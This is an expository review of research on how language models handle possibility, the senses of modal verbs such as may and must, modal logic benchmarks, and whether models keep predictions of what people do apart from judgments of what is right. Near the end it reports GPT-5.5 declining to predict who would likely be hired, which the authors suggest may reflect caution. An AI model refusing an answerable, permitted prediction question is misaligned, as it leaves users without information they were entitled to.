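The researchers computed a direction for each pair of categories in 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They then tested the directions on sentences from three other datasets. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as string probability on every distinction the researchers could test, and sometimes much better. For similar categories, such as improbable and impossible, accuracy was roughly 85%, according to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026). In the smaller models, string probability was sometimes better.

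Michaelov's English sentences came from one of the three datasets. It includes pairs in which either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research, and the word related to research, "microscope", is again the wrong one. String probability systematically got these pairs wrong, as before, but the directions classified them reliably. The directions also worked on Kauf's swapped sentences, so they do more than detect unusual words.

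The researchers also tried directions that account for much of the variation in activations on ordinary Wikipedia text, computed without the modal categories. The best of these did about as well as the modal directions on the microscope sentences, though not on the swapped ones, so a model may need nothing specifically modal to tell travellers from microscopes. By Lepori's labels, only one of the three datasets contains any impossible events, such as someone being born with two wings, so the evidence that the directions carry over to new kinds of impossibility is weaker than the evidence for inconceivable sentences.

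### What the directions measure

Some distinctions appear earlier than others. Lepori and colleagues compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones and, for one model, early stages of training with later stages. In each case, the distinction between the inconceivable and everything else appeared first, followed by the distinction between probable and impossible, then between probable and improbable. The distinction between improbable and impossible, which young children also find difficult, appeared last.

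Model size mattered more for how clearly models represented possibility than for string probability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman found that surprisal did not change substantially with model size, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones in Michaelov's hardest comparison. If these findings hold for other models, a larger model may represent possibility more clearly without giving possible sentences higher probabilities.

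Lepori and colleagues compared the directions with people's ratings of the same sentences. The direction between probable and improbable events closely matched how likely people thought the events were. The direction between impossible and inconceivable events matched how easily people could picture the sentence, which makes sense because one can imagine a cake in a freezer but not a cake in a sigh.

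The direction that separates improbable from impossible events is harder to interpret, because it also correlated with how likely an event seemed, how easy it was to picture, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical. So although the direction can sort events into the right categories, it may partly reflect likelihood or general oddness. A model that relied on it could still mistake a strange enough event for an impossible one.

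A model's activations can contain information that the model never uses, so Lepori and colleagues tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They added the directions to the activations of two models during text generation. Given "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma 2 2B would normally continue with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When the researchers pushed it towards the impossible, it produced "song", "video game" and "snake". But the method often failed. For example, after a push towards the improbable, a model still wrote about someone measuring the furniture with a tape measure or a ruler. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It shows that adding the directions can change what a model writes, but not that the model relies on them without this intervention.

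### Five hours, five days and five years

The clearest comparison between the two measures uses scenarios that adults had classified as possible or impossible. In three of them, someone is about to stay awake for five hours, five days or five years. Lepori and colleagues predicted the share of people who would call each scenario possible. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting proportions, fitted to people's answers about all the other scenarios.

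They made one set of predictions from three of the directions and another from string probability. The figures below are for Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest score in Michaelov's hardest comparison.

| Scenario | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
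| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Using string probability, the regression predicts that about 60% of people would say yes in every row. "Hours", "days" and "years" are all common words that fit easily after "stay awake for 5", so the model gives the three sentences similar probabilities, even though no human being could stay awake for five years. The predictions from the directions fall as they should, but the one for five years is still too high.

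The researchers chose these rows as illustrations, along with three about cleaning, where the directions gave 99% for a car, 94% for a road and 9% for a cloud, and string probability gave 70%, 62% and 57%. Across three sets of human answers, not just these examples, the directions generally gave closer predictions than string probability did. The directions could have had an unfair advantage because they supply three numbers per sentence and string probability supplies only one. The researchers therefore also tried three random directions and three taken from ordinary text, and both sets did worse than the original directions.

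The directions also reflect people's uncertainty. Some people say that cleaning a floor with a hat is impossible, while others call it unlikely. Michael Lepori told Brown University that when people split evenly on a sentence, the models also assigned a probability of about 50%.

But a model can agree with people and still be wrong about what is possible. Randy Gardner stayed awake for about eleven days, so staying awake for five is possible, and the 47% of participants who denied it were wrong. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce this error. That is a good result for a study of how people think, but a user who asks an assistant whether something is possible wants the correct answer, not what most people believe.

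The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor test of whether it can distinguish possible events from impossible ones. That probability also depends on the sentence's length, how common its words are and how well they fit together, and these factors can outweigh what the model has learned about the event. A model may therefore score low even if it can make the distinction, or score high only because the possible sentences used more familiar words.

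### From sentences to answers

A user would ask an assistant "Could someone stay awake for five days?" and read the reply, but none of these experiments involved asking an assistant a question. Michaelov and colleagues used only base models because they wanted to study how models use world knowledge to make predictions, not how well they answer questions about it. Kauf and colleagues left out models with further training for a similar reason.

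The reply could be better than these results suggest. The models in these studies are small compared with current ones, which can have more than a trillion parameters, and an assistant can look up the record for staying awake or reason about what sleep loss does to the body. The reply could also be worse than the activations would allow. Developers train assistants to be careful about health, so an assistant that assumes the user plans to stay awake for five days may answer "No, that would be dangerous", even if its activations indicate that it is possible. Researchers would have to record both the activations and the answer for the same question to test whether the distinction carries over to the answer.

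These experiments also cover only a narrow range of impossibility. A cake cannot bake in a freezer for physical reasons, and people are not born with wings for biological reasons. When a father asks whether he can take a year of parental leave, any obstacle is financial or legal. A model that classifies the snow and fire examples correctly may still be unable to distinguish what a particular family can afford from what most families do.

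It is not clear where the directions would place acts that are possible but wrong, which adults in a hurry often call impossible. If a model's direction between improbable and impossible events placed sneaking onto a bus near the impossible end, the reason might be that the act is rare, that it is wrong, or that people write "you can't do that" about both wrong and impossible acts. Testing common offences such as speeding would help separate these explanations, because rarity could not be the reason if speeding also fell near the impossible end.

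## Do language models pick the right sense of a modal verb?

Even with accurate information about what is possible, a language model can answer wrongly if it interprets a modal verb in the wrong sense. "He may take a year of leave" can mean that he is permitted to take the leave or that he might take it. The law determines whether he is permitted, but a model that picks the second meaning may not take the law into account. Larger models mostly distinguish the senses of *may* and *must* when the surrounding text makes them clear, though some seem to default to the more common sense when it doesn't. There is much less evidence on *can* and *should*.

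*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem. Josef Ruppenhofer and Ines Rehbein published a scheme for labelling the senses of English modals in 2012, and a year later Aynat Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a more detailed one. Others trained programs to reproduce such labels. In 2016 Ana Marasović and Anette Frank found that tense, negation and the difference between states and actions helped a neural network classify modals. Later programs used activations from the language model BERT, and in 2024 a team classified the senses of French *pouvoir*. These programs learned from labelled sentences, so their success shows that text contains enough clues to identify the sense, but not that a language model uses those clues without such training.

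### Two senses of *may* and *must*

Başar and colleagues tested seven models without training them further. Three were general models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and RoBERTa (110 million). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so it can also use the words that follow the modal. The other four were much smaller versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two trained only on about 5 million words of speech to children and two on a similar amount of Wikipedia text.

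For each use of a modal, a model computes a vector, which is a list of activations. The researchers averaged the vectors of known epistemic uses and, separately, those of known root uses, which for these two verbs mostly express permission or obligation. They then classified each new use by which average it was closer to, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

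Here v is the vector of the new use, c is one of the averages, v · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |v| is the length of v. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the root average was (3, 1) and the epistemic average was (1, 3). A new use at (2, 3) has a cosine of 0.79 with the root average and 0.96 with the epistemic average, so the method classifies it as epistemic.

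The examples came from four datasets. The largest, EPOS, has about 2,000 sentences from European Parliament debates and film subtitles, without their surrounding text. The senses were labelled automatically, using patterns of paraphrase, so some labels are wrong. The second dataset has 160 items from a brain study, and 25 adults had confirmed the intended senses. In one item, Snow White lives in a castle and a princess "declares that the dwarfs must too". In its partner, sunlight turns trolls to stone and a wizard "figures that the dwarfs must too". The third has 328 utterances from recordings of British mothers and toddlers, and the fourth has the same utterances, each with up to five earlier adult utterances included.

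The table gives the share of uses that the method identified correctly for the three general models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Dataset | Root *may* | Epistemic *may* | Root *must* | Epistemic *must* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | EPOS, no context | 26% | 99% | 99% | 8% |
| Pythia | EPOS, no context | 27% | 99% | 98% | 19% |
| RoBERTa | EPOS, no context | 95% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-2 | Confirmed items, with context | 97% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
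| Pythia | Confirmed items, with context | 90% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa | Confirmed items, with context | 100% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

Without context, GPT-2 and Pythia did well only on the sense that is more common in written English. In American corpora of mostly written text, 83% of uses of *may* are epistemic and 84% of uses of *must* are root. Most examples of *must* in EPOS are epistemic, so the make-up of EPOS does not explain why the models did well on root *must*. With helpful context, both models correctly identified at least 90% of the examples of each sense.

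These figures are frequencies of word senses, so the share of uses of *may* that are epistemic doesn't show how many fathers take a year of leave. A model that read "A father may take a year" as a guess, because *may* usually introduces one, would do so even in a country where every father took a year. This mistake could lead to a base-rate reading, since the truth of a guess depends on what is likely. But *must* more often expresses obligation, so the same habit would lead a model to read "He must take a year" as a rule. Preferring the more common sense of a modal verb therefore doesn't always mean preferring the sense about likelihood.

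### How much does context help?

A few extreme vectors may also explain the low scores. A score of 8%, far below chance, means that most epistemic uses of *must* were closer to the root average than to the average of their own kind. If nine epistemic uses were at (1, 3) and a tenth was at (100, 0), their average would be (10.9, 2.7), and the method would classify the nine as root. Models like GPT-2 often produce extreme activations for the first token of a text, and a sentence without context may begin with the modal, as in "May I come in?" or "Must be the rain." Any text before the modal would remove this problem, even if it had nothing to do with the modal's sense. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence before each example would show how much of the pattern comes from the frequency of the senses.

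In a second test, which does not depend on averages, Başar and colleagues measured the surprisal of the modal in the confirmed items, where the words after the reporting verb are the same for both senses. For the three general models, *may* had lower surprisal in epistemic contexts and *must* had lower surprisal in root ones, as the frequencies would predict. Much of this difference came from the words that introduce the clause. It shrank considerably when the researchers removed "the princess declares that" and kept the sentence about Snow White, but changed little when they removed the Snow White sentence and kept that phrase. So the models may mainly have learned that *must* often follows verbs like *declare*.

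GPT-2's scores with the averages followed the same order. It identified the sense of *must* in 97% of the full items, 90% of those without the background sentence and 78% of those without the reporting verb. So it could use the background alone to some extent, but nobody checked whether people still found the sense clear in the shortened items.

Earlier utterances also helped the models identify epistemic *must* in recordings of ordinary conversation. GPT-2's score rose from 26% to 75%, and Pythia's rose from 58% to 77%. Without context, GPT-2 identified only 27% of epistemic uses of *may*, even though this sense is more common in written English. The recordings contain just 16 such uses, so the low score may be due to chance.

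The four small models identified between 38% and 74% of the senses in the confirmed items. Whether they were trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia made little difference. Başar and colleagues conclude that model size matters more than the kind of training text. But the small models were trained on far less text than the general ones, so the difference in performance could come from the amount of text rather than the number of parameters.

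The study has other limits. Its frequencies come from published corpora, not from the models' own training text. It tested only two English modals, and no model with more than 6.9 billion parameters. It also treated all root senses as one class. The main uncertainty in "Can a man take a year of parental leave?" is between two root senses, what the law allows and what a family can manage, and a model could pass this test without being able to tell them apart.

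### Does the word *must* create an obligation?

The sentence "I must play with the boy's cars" contains *must*, but few people would say the speaker has a duty to play with them. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, argue that models judge such sentences by the modal rather than by the situation. They made versions of about 440 everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", with *must*, *should*, *ought to* or *have to*, and asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", given its context and meaning.

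GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, said yes to 2% of the sentences without these words and 98% of those with them. For five other models, the rate rose from 4% or less without the words to between 54% and 96% with them. Negative versions had a similar effect. GPT-4o also said yes to 98% of the sentences with "must not".

People also responded to *must*, but less strongly. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate sentences with and without the word from 1 (no obligation at all) to 5 (a clear obligation). Adding *must* raised the average rating for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

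Another set of sentences described people doing their jobs, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. People rated these sentences 3.11 on average even without a modal, presumably because they inferred a duty from the job. GPT-4o labeled only 6% of the sentences deontic without a modal, but 99% with one.

The problem with this experiment is that "deontic" is ambiguous. In linguistics, the label depends on what a sentence expresses, not on whether it is true. "I must play with the boy's cars" can be deontic even if the speaker has no such duty, while "I keep samples sealed" is not deontic because it only describes what someone does. GPT-4o's answers are close to a linguist's. The people in the study instead judged whether "the context of the sentence" implied an obligation, and that wording directs attention away from the modal.

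Park and colleagues tried two other wordings. Asking whether the sentence "is an obligation" gave a similar result, but this wording has the same ambiguity. In the strictest version, they asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone (a model from LG) answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal. Other models still answered yes more often when the sentence had a modal. The objection therefore seems right about GPT-4o but does not explain every model's answers. The strict wording isn't a fair test either, since few duties hold in all cases. A better question would be whether the speaker would be doing something wrong by not playing with the cars.

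As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose showing the model a few labelled examples and asking it to explain its reasoning. They labelled the examples by meaning, not by whether they contain a modal. "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" counts as an obligation, while "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party" does not. The next table shows how often models still classified everyday sentences containing a modal as obligations.

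| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2 7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 62% | 94% | 88% |
| One example of each kind | 8% | 75% | 48% |
| Two examples of each kind | 6% | 78% | 41% |
| Two of each kind, plus reasoning | 8% | 47% | 28% |

With the full remedy, the six models still answered yes to an average of 95% of the sentences about people's jobs. Exaone, which is not in that average, did much worse, dropping from 99% without the remedy to 44% with it. Reasoning without examples was unreliable. GPT-4o mini still classified at least 94% of the everyday sentences as obligations under each of three instructions to reason.

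GPT-4o's improvement after seeing two examples also supports the objection about wording, since two examples can show a model which meaning of "deontic" the researchers intend but can hardly teach it what a duty is. Qwen2's answers changed much less, so it may really have been relying on the modal.

For another experiment, researchers wrote 110 stories in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town. The researchers asked models whether the person still had to keep the commitment. Adding *must* did not consistently make the models more likely to say yes. A model may therefore use a modal to label a sentence without using it to judge what someone ought to do.

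These results don't show that models infer rules from how often things happen. The results for job descriptions are slight evidence against this, since GPT-4o rarely treated a statement of what a technician does as a statement of what she must do. The experiments also test how models read modal verbs, not how often they write them. On that separate question, *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, 2026) finds that models use *must* and *should* less than people do.

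### From *must* to *may*

Another way to test whether a model understands a sentence is to ask it what follows from that sentence. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on matching inferences about rules and about knowledge. In standard deontic logic, if someone is obliged to do something, they are permitted to do it. Similarly, if something is certain, it is possible. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the inferences from certainty to possibility but only 57% of those from obligation to permission.

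GPT-4o was also inconsistent. It always accepted that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory, but it often rejected the logically equivalent inference that if something is obligatory, it is permitted.

Some of these rejections look reasonable. One of the five phrases Ozeki and colleagues used for permission was "can choose to". GPT-4o rejected the inference that someone who must look after their health can choose to do so, explaining that a choice makes the action optional. Most English speakers would probably agree. But if the five phrases were equally common, this one appeared in only 20% of the items, and GPT-4o rejected 43%. The other phrases may have had a weaker effect of the same kind, because people who are told they are allowed to do something often infer that they don't have to. When the prompt included one solved example of each type of inference, GPT-4o's score rose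 to 82%.

Logic and ordinary usage also differ in how they treat "or". Standard deontic logic allows the conclusion "You must pay your taxes or evade them" from "You must pay your taxes". Kratzer's truth conditions do too, since anyone who pays in all the best worlds also pays or evades in all of them. People find the conclusion absurd because it seems to offer evasion as an acceptable alternative, a problem philosophers call Ross's paradox. The models tended to accept such conclusions. They also accepted that someone who may travel to Japan or France may travel to Japan, which people find obvious but standard deontic logic does not allow. So the models did not consistently follow either the logic or ordinary usage.

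The content of the sentences also affected accuracy. GPT-4o got 94% of the inferences about rules right when they fitted common sense, but 72% when they went against it, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A model that reasoned only from the form of the sentences would have scored the same on both. Microsoft's Phi-4 did better on the inferences that went against common sense, with 88% right compared with 76% for the others. The sentences that went against common sense contradict what people approve of rather than what they usually do, so this result does not show whether frequency has a similar effect.

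### *Might*, *must* and *probably*

To answer questions about likelihood, a model has to understand how strong a claim an epistemic word makes. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences with *if*, *might* and *must*. On inferences that logicians agree about, accuracy ranged from 45%, slightly worse than guessing, to 90%. Almost all the models made the basic mistake of accepting inferences such as "The lost phone might be in the car, and it might be at the office, so it might be in both places at once."

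Some models also gave contradictory answers. Suppose a dog, Fido, is either inside or in the garden, and nobody knows which. One can then say both that either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden, and that it is not the case that he must be in the garden. These premises do not imply that he is inside, but several GPT-4 models answered that they do. The same models rejected that conclusion when the second premise was that Fido *might not* be in the garden, even though they accepted that "might not" implies "not must".

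Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models had overgeneralised a simpler rule, which infers A from "A or B" and "not B". Of the two versions, only the one with "not must" looks like this rule. The models' answers would be inconsistent even if they had read *must* as an obligation, as long as they did so throughout. Asking the models to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 80% to 89%, but some of the contradictions remained.

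*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested whether models choose the right modal for the evidence. In one story, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the clues rule out the red and green boxes, the toy *must* be in the blue one, but if they rule out only the red box, it *might* be in the blue one. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, and four with 70 or 72 billion did so 80% to 95% of the time. In an earlier study with a similar task, adults scored 97% to 100%.

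The smaller models look worse when scored on pairs of stories. Qwen2 7B was right about 51% of the stories but got both versions right in only 2% of pairs, so it must have nearly always given the same answer whatever the evidence. Qwen2.5 72B got both right in 91% of pairs. Models generally did better when the answer was *must* than when it was *might*. Li and colleagues also asked models to choose between *know*, *believe* and *doubt* in stories about people with mistaken beliefs. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 73%, and all eight were better at reporting facts than beliefs.

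The most recent of these tests, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), adds the word *probably*. It puts 14,320 yes-or-no questions to 29 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One set of questions tests whether a model confuses what is possible with what is likely. For example, a model is told that Savir might be at a party and asked whether he will probably be there. That doesn't follow, but across all models and wordings, the models gave the benchmark's answer only 45% of the time.

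Many models simply tended to say yes or to say no. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was "yes" and where it was "no", and took the lower of the two:

floor = min(accuracy on "yes" questions, accuracy on "no" questions)

A model that always answers yes has a floor of 0, and one that guesses has a floor of about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. The highest was 0.68, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.57.

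These figures probably underestimate the stronger models, because some of the expected answers are doubtful. One question starts from the premise that Savir might be at the party, then asks "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The expected answer is "yes", but the premise doesn't settle how likely he is to come, so a careful reader could decline to answer either way. Other questions are worded "Does it not follow that ...?", where "yes" can mean either that it does follow or that it doesn't. Accuracy on that wording was only 29%.

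The models differ much more clearly on the positive questions alone. Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time both when the conclusion followed and when it didn't. Opus 4.7 scored 89% and 87%. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted almost every conclusion, so it scored nearly 100% when the conclusion followed and 3% when it didn't. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first word of each answer, so an assistant that reasons before replying may do better.

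The benchmark also includes inferring *certainly* from *probably*, an error close to treating the rare as impossible. Someone makes this error by concluding "He certainly won't take a year" from "He probably won't take a year." The models were right about this inference 68% of the time overall, compared with 45% for the inference from *might* to *probably*. But the questions were about whether people would attend parties and meetings, not whether they were able or allowed to.

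## Do language models keep what is common apart from what is right?

Language models mostly give different answers when asked what people do and what people should do. In the studies so far, models that predicted bad behaviour seldom answered that it was right. There is weaker evidence of the opposite influence, in which a model's values alter its estimates of what is common, and one of the main experiments is flawed.

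### Reporting a friend

The whistleblower study mentioned earlier, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, asked models whether people report a crime and whether reporting it is right. It also asked a third question, "Do you report it in that situation?" The crimes ranged from minor ones, such as shoving someone in a hallway, to critical ones, such as beating someone so badly that they need hospital care. The offenders ranged from strangers to members of the witness's family. Combining these with three types of crime and several wordings gave 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question. Six models answered them, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

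On average, the models said that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases, but that people report in only about half. When a witness's best friend was burgling a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report the friend but that people don't, because of loyalty. The models said they would themselves report in more than 90% of cases, in line with their judgments of what was right.

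The models predicted that far fewer people would report relatives than strangers, but their judgments of whether reporting was right hardly changed. If they had inferred what is right from what people do, they would have judged reporting to be right much less often when the offender was a relative. The test was fairly easy, however, because most people would say that a witness should report a serious assault, and a model could give that answer from memory. The answers were also limited to yes or no, so a model that answers "no" to "Do people report it?" may still estimate that 40% of witnesses do.

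The researchers worry that models give advice detached from how people behave. This seems a weak criticism of the answers to "Do you report it?", because a model that did whatever it expected most people to do would be basing its decision on what is common. The worry is more convincing if loyalty to a relative is itself a moral reason, as many people believe, since the models gave loyalty little weight in their own decisions.

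Four versions of OLMo, an open model, were less consistent. Two of them rated reporting as right in 77% and 84% of cases and predicted that people would report in 13% and 11%. Their own decisions to report fell in between, at 61% and 53%. A third version predicted that people would report in 75% of cases but rated reporting as right in 58%.

The study provides no evidence that the predictions were accurate. The predictions and the answers of four people ranked the cases in a similar order, but the researchers had asked these people whether each case *should* be reported, while the predictions were about whether people *do* report it.

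### What onlookers would do and should do

Models may be worse at saying what people should do than what they would do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how onlookers would and should react to 450 breaches of social norms, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. The onlookers were close friends or relatives of the offender, acquaintances, or strangers. Possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender and informing an authority. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

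The researchers then reduced each reaction to whether the onlooker punished the offender in some way, with gossip and avoidance counting as punishment. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted punishments that matched the raters' majority) and recall (the share of the majority's punishments that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

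The models did worse on what onlookers should do than on what they would do. For close friends and relatives, their average F1 was 0.69 on "would" and 0.62 on "should". For acquaintances, it was 0.56 and 0.46. Elsewhere the paper gives higher averages for "would", about 0.8 and 0.7, but "should" is lower under either set of figures.

Rai and colleagues conclude that models are better at learning how people behave than what people expect of one another. The scoring may account for part of the gap, because F1 depends on how often punishment is the right answer. A model that always predicts punishment has an F1 of 0.75 if the raters choose punishment in 60% of cases, but only 0.57 if they choose it in 40%. People in the study said onlookers would gossip but shouldn't, so they may well have recommended punishment less often than they expected it.

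When asked what onlookers would do, the models often predicted gossip, but when asked what onlookers should do, they often recommended confronting the offender. The human raters preferred restraint in answer to both questions. The models' recommendations were therefore too harsh by the raters' standards, but the models had not simply repeated their predictions of what was common.

### Who will get the job, and who should?

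*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark contains 697 scenarios, each with two people who have identical qualifications or records. One belongs to a historically privileged group, usually White men, and the other to a marginalised one. In one scenario, two applicants of different races compete for an interview for a field service technician job. The researchers ask a model who is likely to get the interview and, separately, who should get it. Other scenarios concern housing, education, criminal sentences, customer service and online content moderation.

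Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as favouring the privileged person, favouring the marginalised person or treating them equally. A human annotator agreed with 98.8% of the labels in a sample of 720. The benchmark then calculates three numbers:

- The normative engagement rate (NER) is the share of scenarios in which the model treats both people equally when deciding what should happen.
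- The normative leakage rate (NLR) is the share in which it gives both people the same outcome, or declines to choose between them, when predicting what will happen.
- Normative–descriptive separation (NDS) is the difference between the two.

NER = E(decide) / N(decide)

NLR = E(predict) / N(predict)

NDS = NER − NLR

Here E is the number of equal verdicts and N is the number of scenarios. In the sentencing scenarios, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave both defendants the same sentence when deciding, but predicted equal sentences only 24% of the time. Its NDS was therefore 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76. A model that gave the same verdict to both questions in every scenario would have an NDS of zero.

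The table shows averages over the six areas. Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The last column comes from a rerun explained below.

| Model | NER | NLR | NDS | NDS without "must select one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.24 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.18 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.66 | 0.22 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
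| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.73 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.98 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The results for sentencing, customer service and content moderation are good evidence that these models did not infer what is right from what is common. Each of the six models treated both people equally in 94% to 100% of its decisions in these areas. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal service for two customers in 98% of scenarios, but treated them equally in every decision.

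In the hiring and housing scenarios, only one person can get the interview or the flat. The prompt for decisions ended with "You must select one candidate," an instruction missing from the prompt for predictions. When making decisions, a model could therefore decline to choose only by disobeying the instruction. This explains GPT-5.5's negative score. In hiring, it declined to predict a winner in all 150 scenarios but picked someone in 44% of its decisions, so its NDS was 0.56 − 1.00 = −0.44. When Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction, GPT-5.5 declined to choose in every hiring and housing scenario, and its overall score rose to +0.02.

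NDS is also a net figure, so changes of verdict in opposite directions cancel out. Qwen3-32B made unequal predictions but equal decisions in 21% of scenarios, and equal predictions but unequal decisions in 15%. Its score is therefore +0.06, although its prediction and decision differed in more than a third of scenarios.

A low NLR does not mean that a model's predictions are accurate. In one scenario, two men have pleaded guilty to loitering, and the probation department has recommended the same fine and community service for both. The most likely sentence for each is probably the recommended one, even if courts discriminate on average. In many cases where discrimination is well documented, the most likely outcome is likewise the same for both groups. For an audit published in 2004, economists sent American employers applications that differed only in the name. About 10% of applicants with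 typically White names received a callback, compared with about 6% of those with typically Black names. The gap is large, but the most likely outcome for any single applicant was no callback. A model that predicted this for both applicants would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as "leakage".

GPT-5.5's refusals are harder to defend in the hiring scenarios, which ask who is more likely to be picked. If employers favour White applicants even slightly, the White applicant is the better guess. GPT-5.5 may have been cautious, or its commitment to equal treatment may have influenced its prediction. The benchmark results are consistent with both explanations.

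### "Should", "likely" and the first name on the list

The word *should* had almost no effect on these results. Bhargava and colleagues wrote a shorter prompt in which they told the model "You are the sole decision maker" and asked what outcome each person should get. In the matching question about frequency, they asked what outcome each person was most likely to get "in the real world". They then replaced "should get" or "is most likely to get" with "does get" and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the average NDS on 20 scenarios from each area.

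| Model | Both words | Without *should* | Without *likely* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.83 | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.51 | +0.48 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Telling a model that it was the decision maker was enough to make it decide rather than predict, so the word *should* was redundant. People often rely on context in the same way. The result might be different for a question where *should* is the only clue.

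Removing *likely* had a much larger effect. The phrase "in the real world" still called for a prediction, but several models gave equal verdicts more often, as they did when deciding. GPT-OSS 120B's score fell almost to zero. When the question became less clear, these models moved towards what should happen, or declined to distinguish between the two people, instead of relying on what usually happens.

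The order in which the prompt listed the two people also had a large effect. The main test always listed the privileged person first. When the researchers reversed the order, all six models tended to favour the person now listed first if the scenario required them to choose one.

To separate this habit from a preference for a group, the researchers scored each unequal choice +1 if it favoured the privileged person and −1 if it favoured the marginalised person. They averaged these scores for each order. If a is the average with the privileged person first and b is the average with the marginalised person first, then

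preference for a group = (a + b) / 2

preference for the first person = (a − b) / 2

In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 when the privileged applicant was listed first and −0.91 when the marginalised applicant was. Its preference for a group was about −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised applicant, and its preference for the first person listed was about +0.80. Sonnet mostly hired whoever was listed first, but the +0.68 alone would have suggested that it usually hires the kind of person employers usually hire. Once the order was averaged out, all six models leaned towards the marginalised applicant in hiring, with scores from −0.11 to −0.58, although most of their predictions favoured the privileged applicant.

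Reversing the order changed the models' average NDS by at most 0.15 and did not affect their ranking. But adding names to the candidates lowered Sonnet's score from +0.55 to +0.44 and reordered the models in the middle, so the ranking depends partly on the prompt.

### Is equal treatment the right answer?

When a model makes a decision, the benchmark counts an equal verdict as correct, because only race, sex, class or age could explain a difference in treatment between two people with identical qualifications. American anti-discrimination law generally forbids employers to treat applicants differently for such reasons. Economists also use equal treatment as the standard when they send out matched applications to measure discrimination.

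Not everyone accepts it. Supporters of affirmative action may hold that an employer choosing between equally good applicants should choose the one from the disadvantaged group. Bhargava and colleagues mention the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Applied to a tie between two applicants, this could favour the poorer one. Opponents of affirmative action reply that an applicant who loses a job because of his race has a complaint, whatever advantages other members of his group enjoy.

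Equal treatment is also hard to define when there is only one flat. A landlord who refuses to choose treats both applicants equally but leaves the flat empty. Drawing lots would be fair, but one applicant would still get the flat, and the benchmark would count that as unequal. Unfairness between identical applicants appears only as a pattern over many choices.

NDS can miss a distinction that a model makes between what is common and what is right, so the researchers are only partly right that it stays meaningful whichever view is correct. They argue that it measures whether a model distinguishes the two questions, regardless of which group it favours. Suppose a model predicts in every scenario that the White applicant will get the interview, but decides that the Black applicant should. It answers the two questions differently every time, but it never gives an equal verdict, so its NDS is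 0 − 0 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted one applicant and chose the other in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, and these reversals added nothing to its score. Someone who believes in favouring the disadvantaged would also have to check which group the model's choices favoured.

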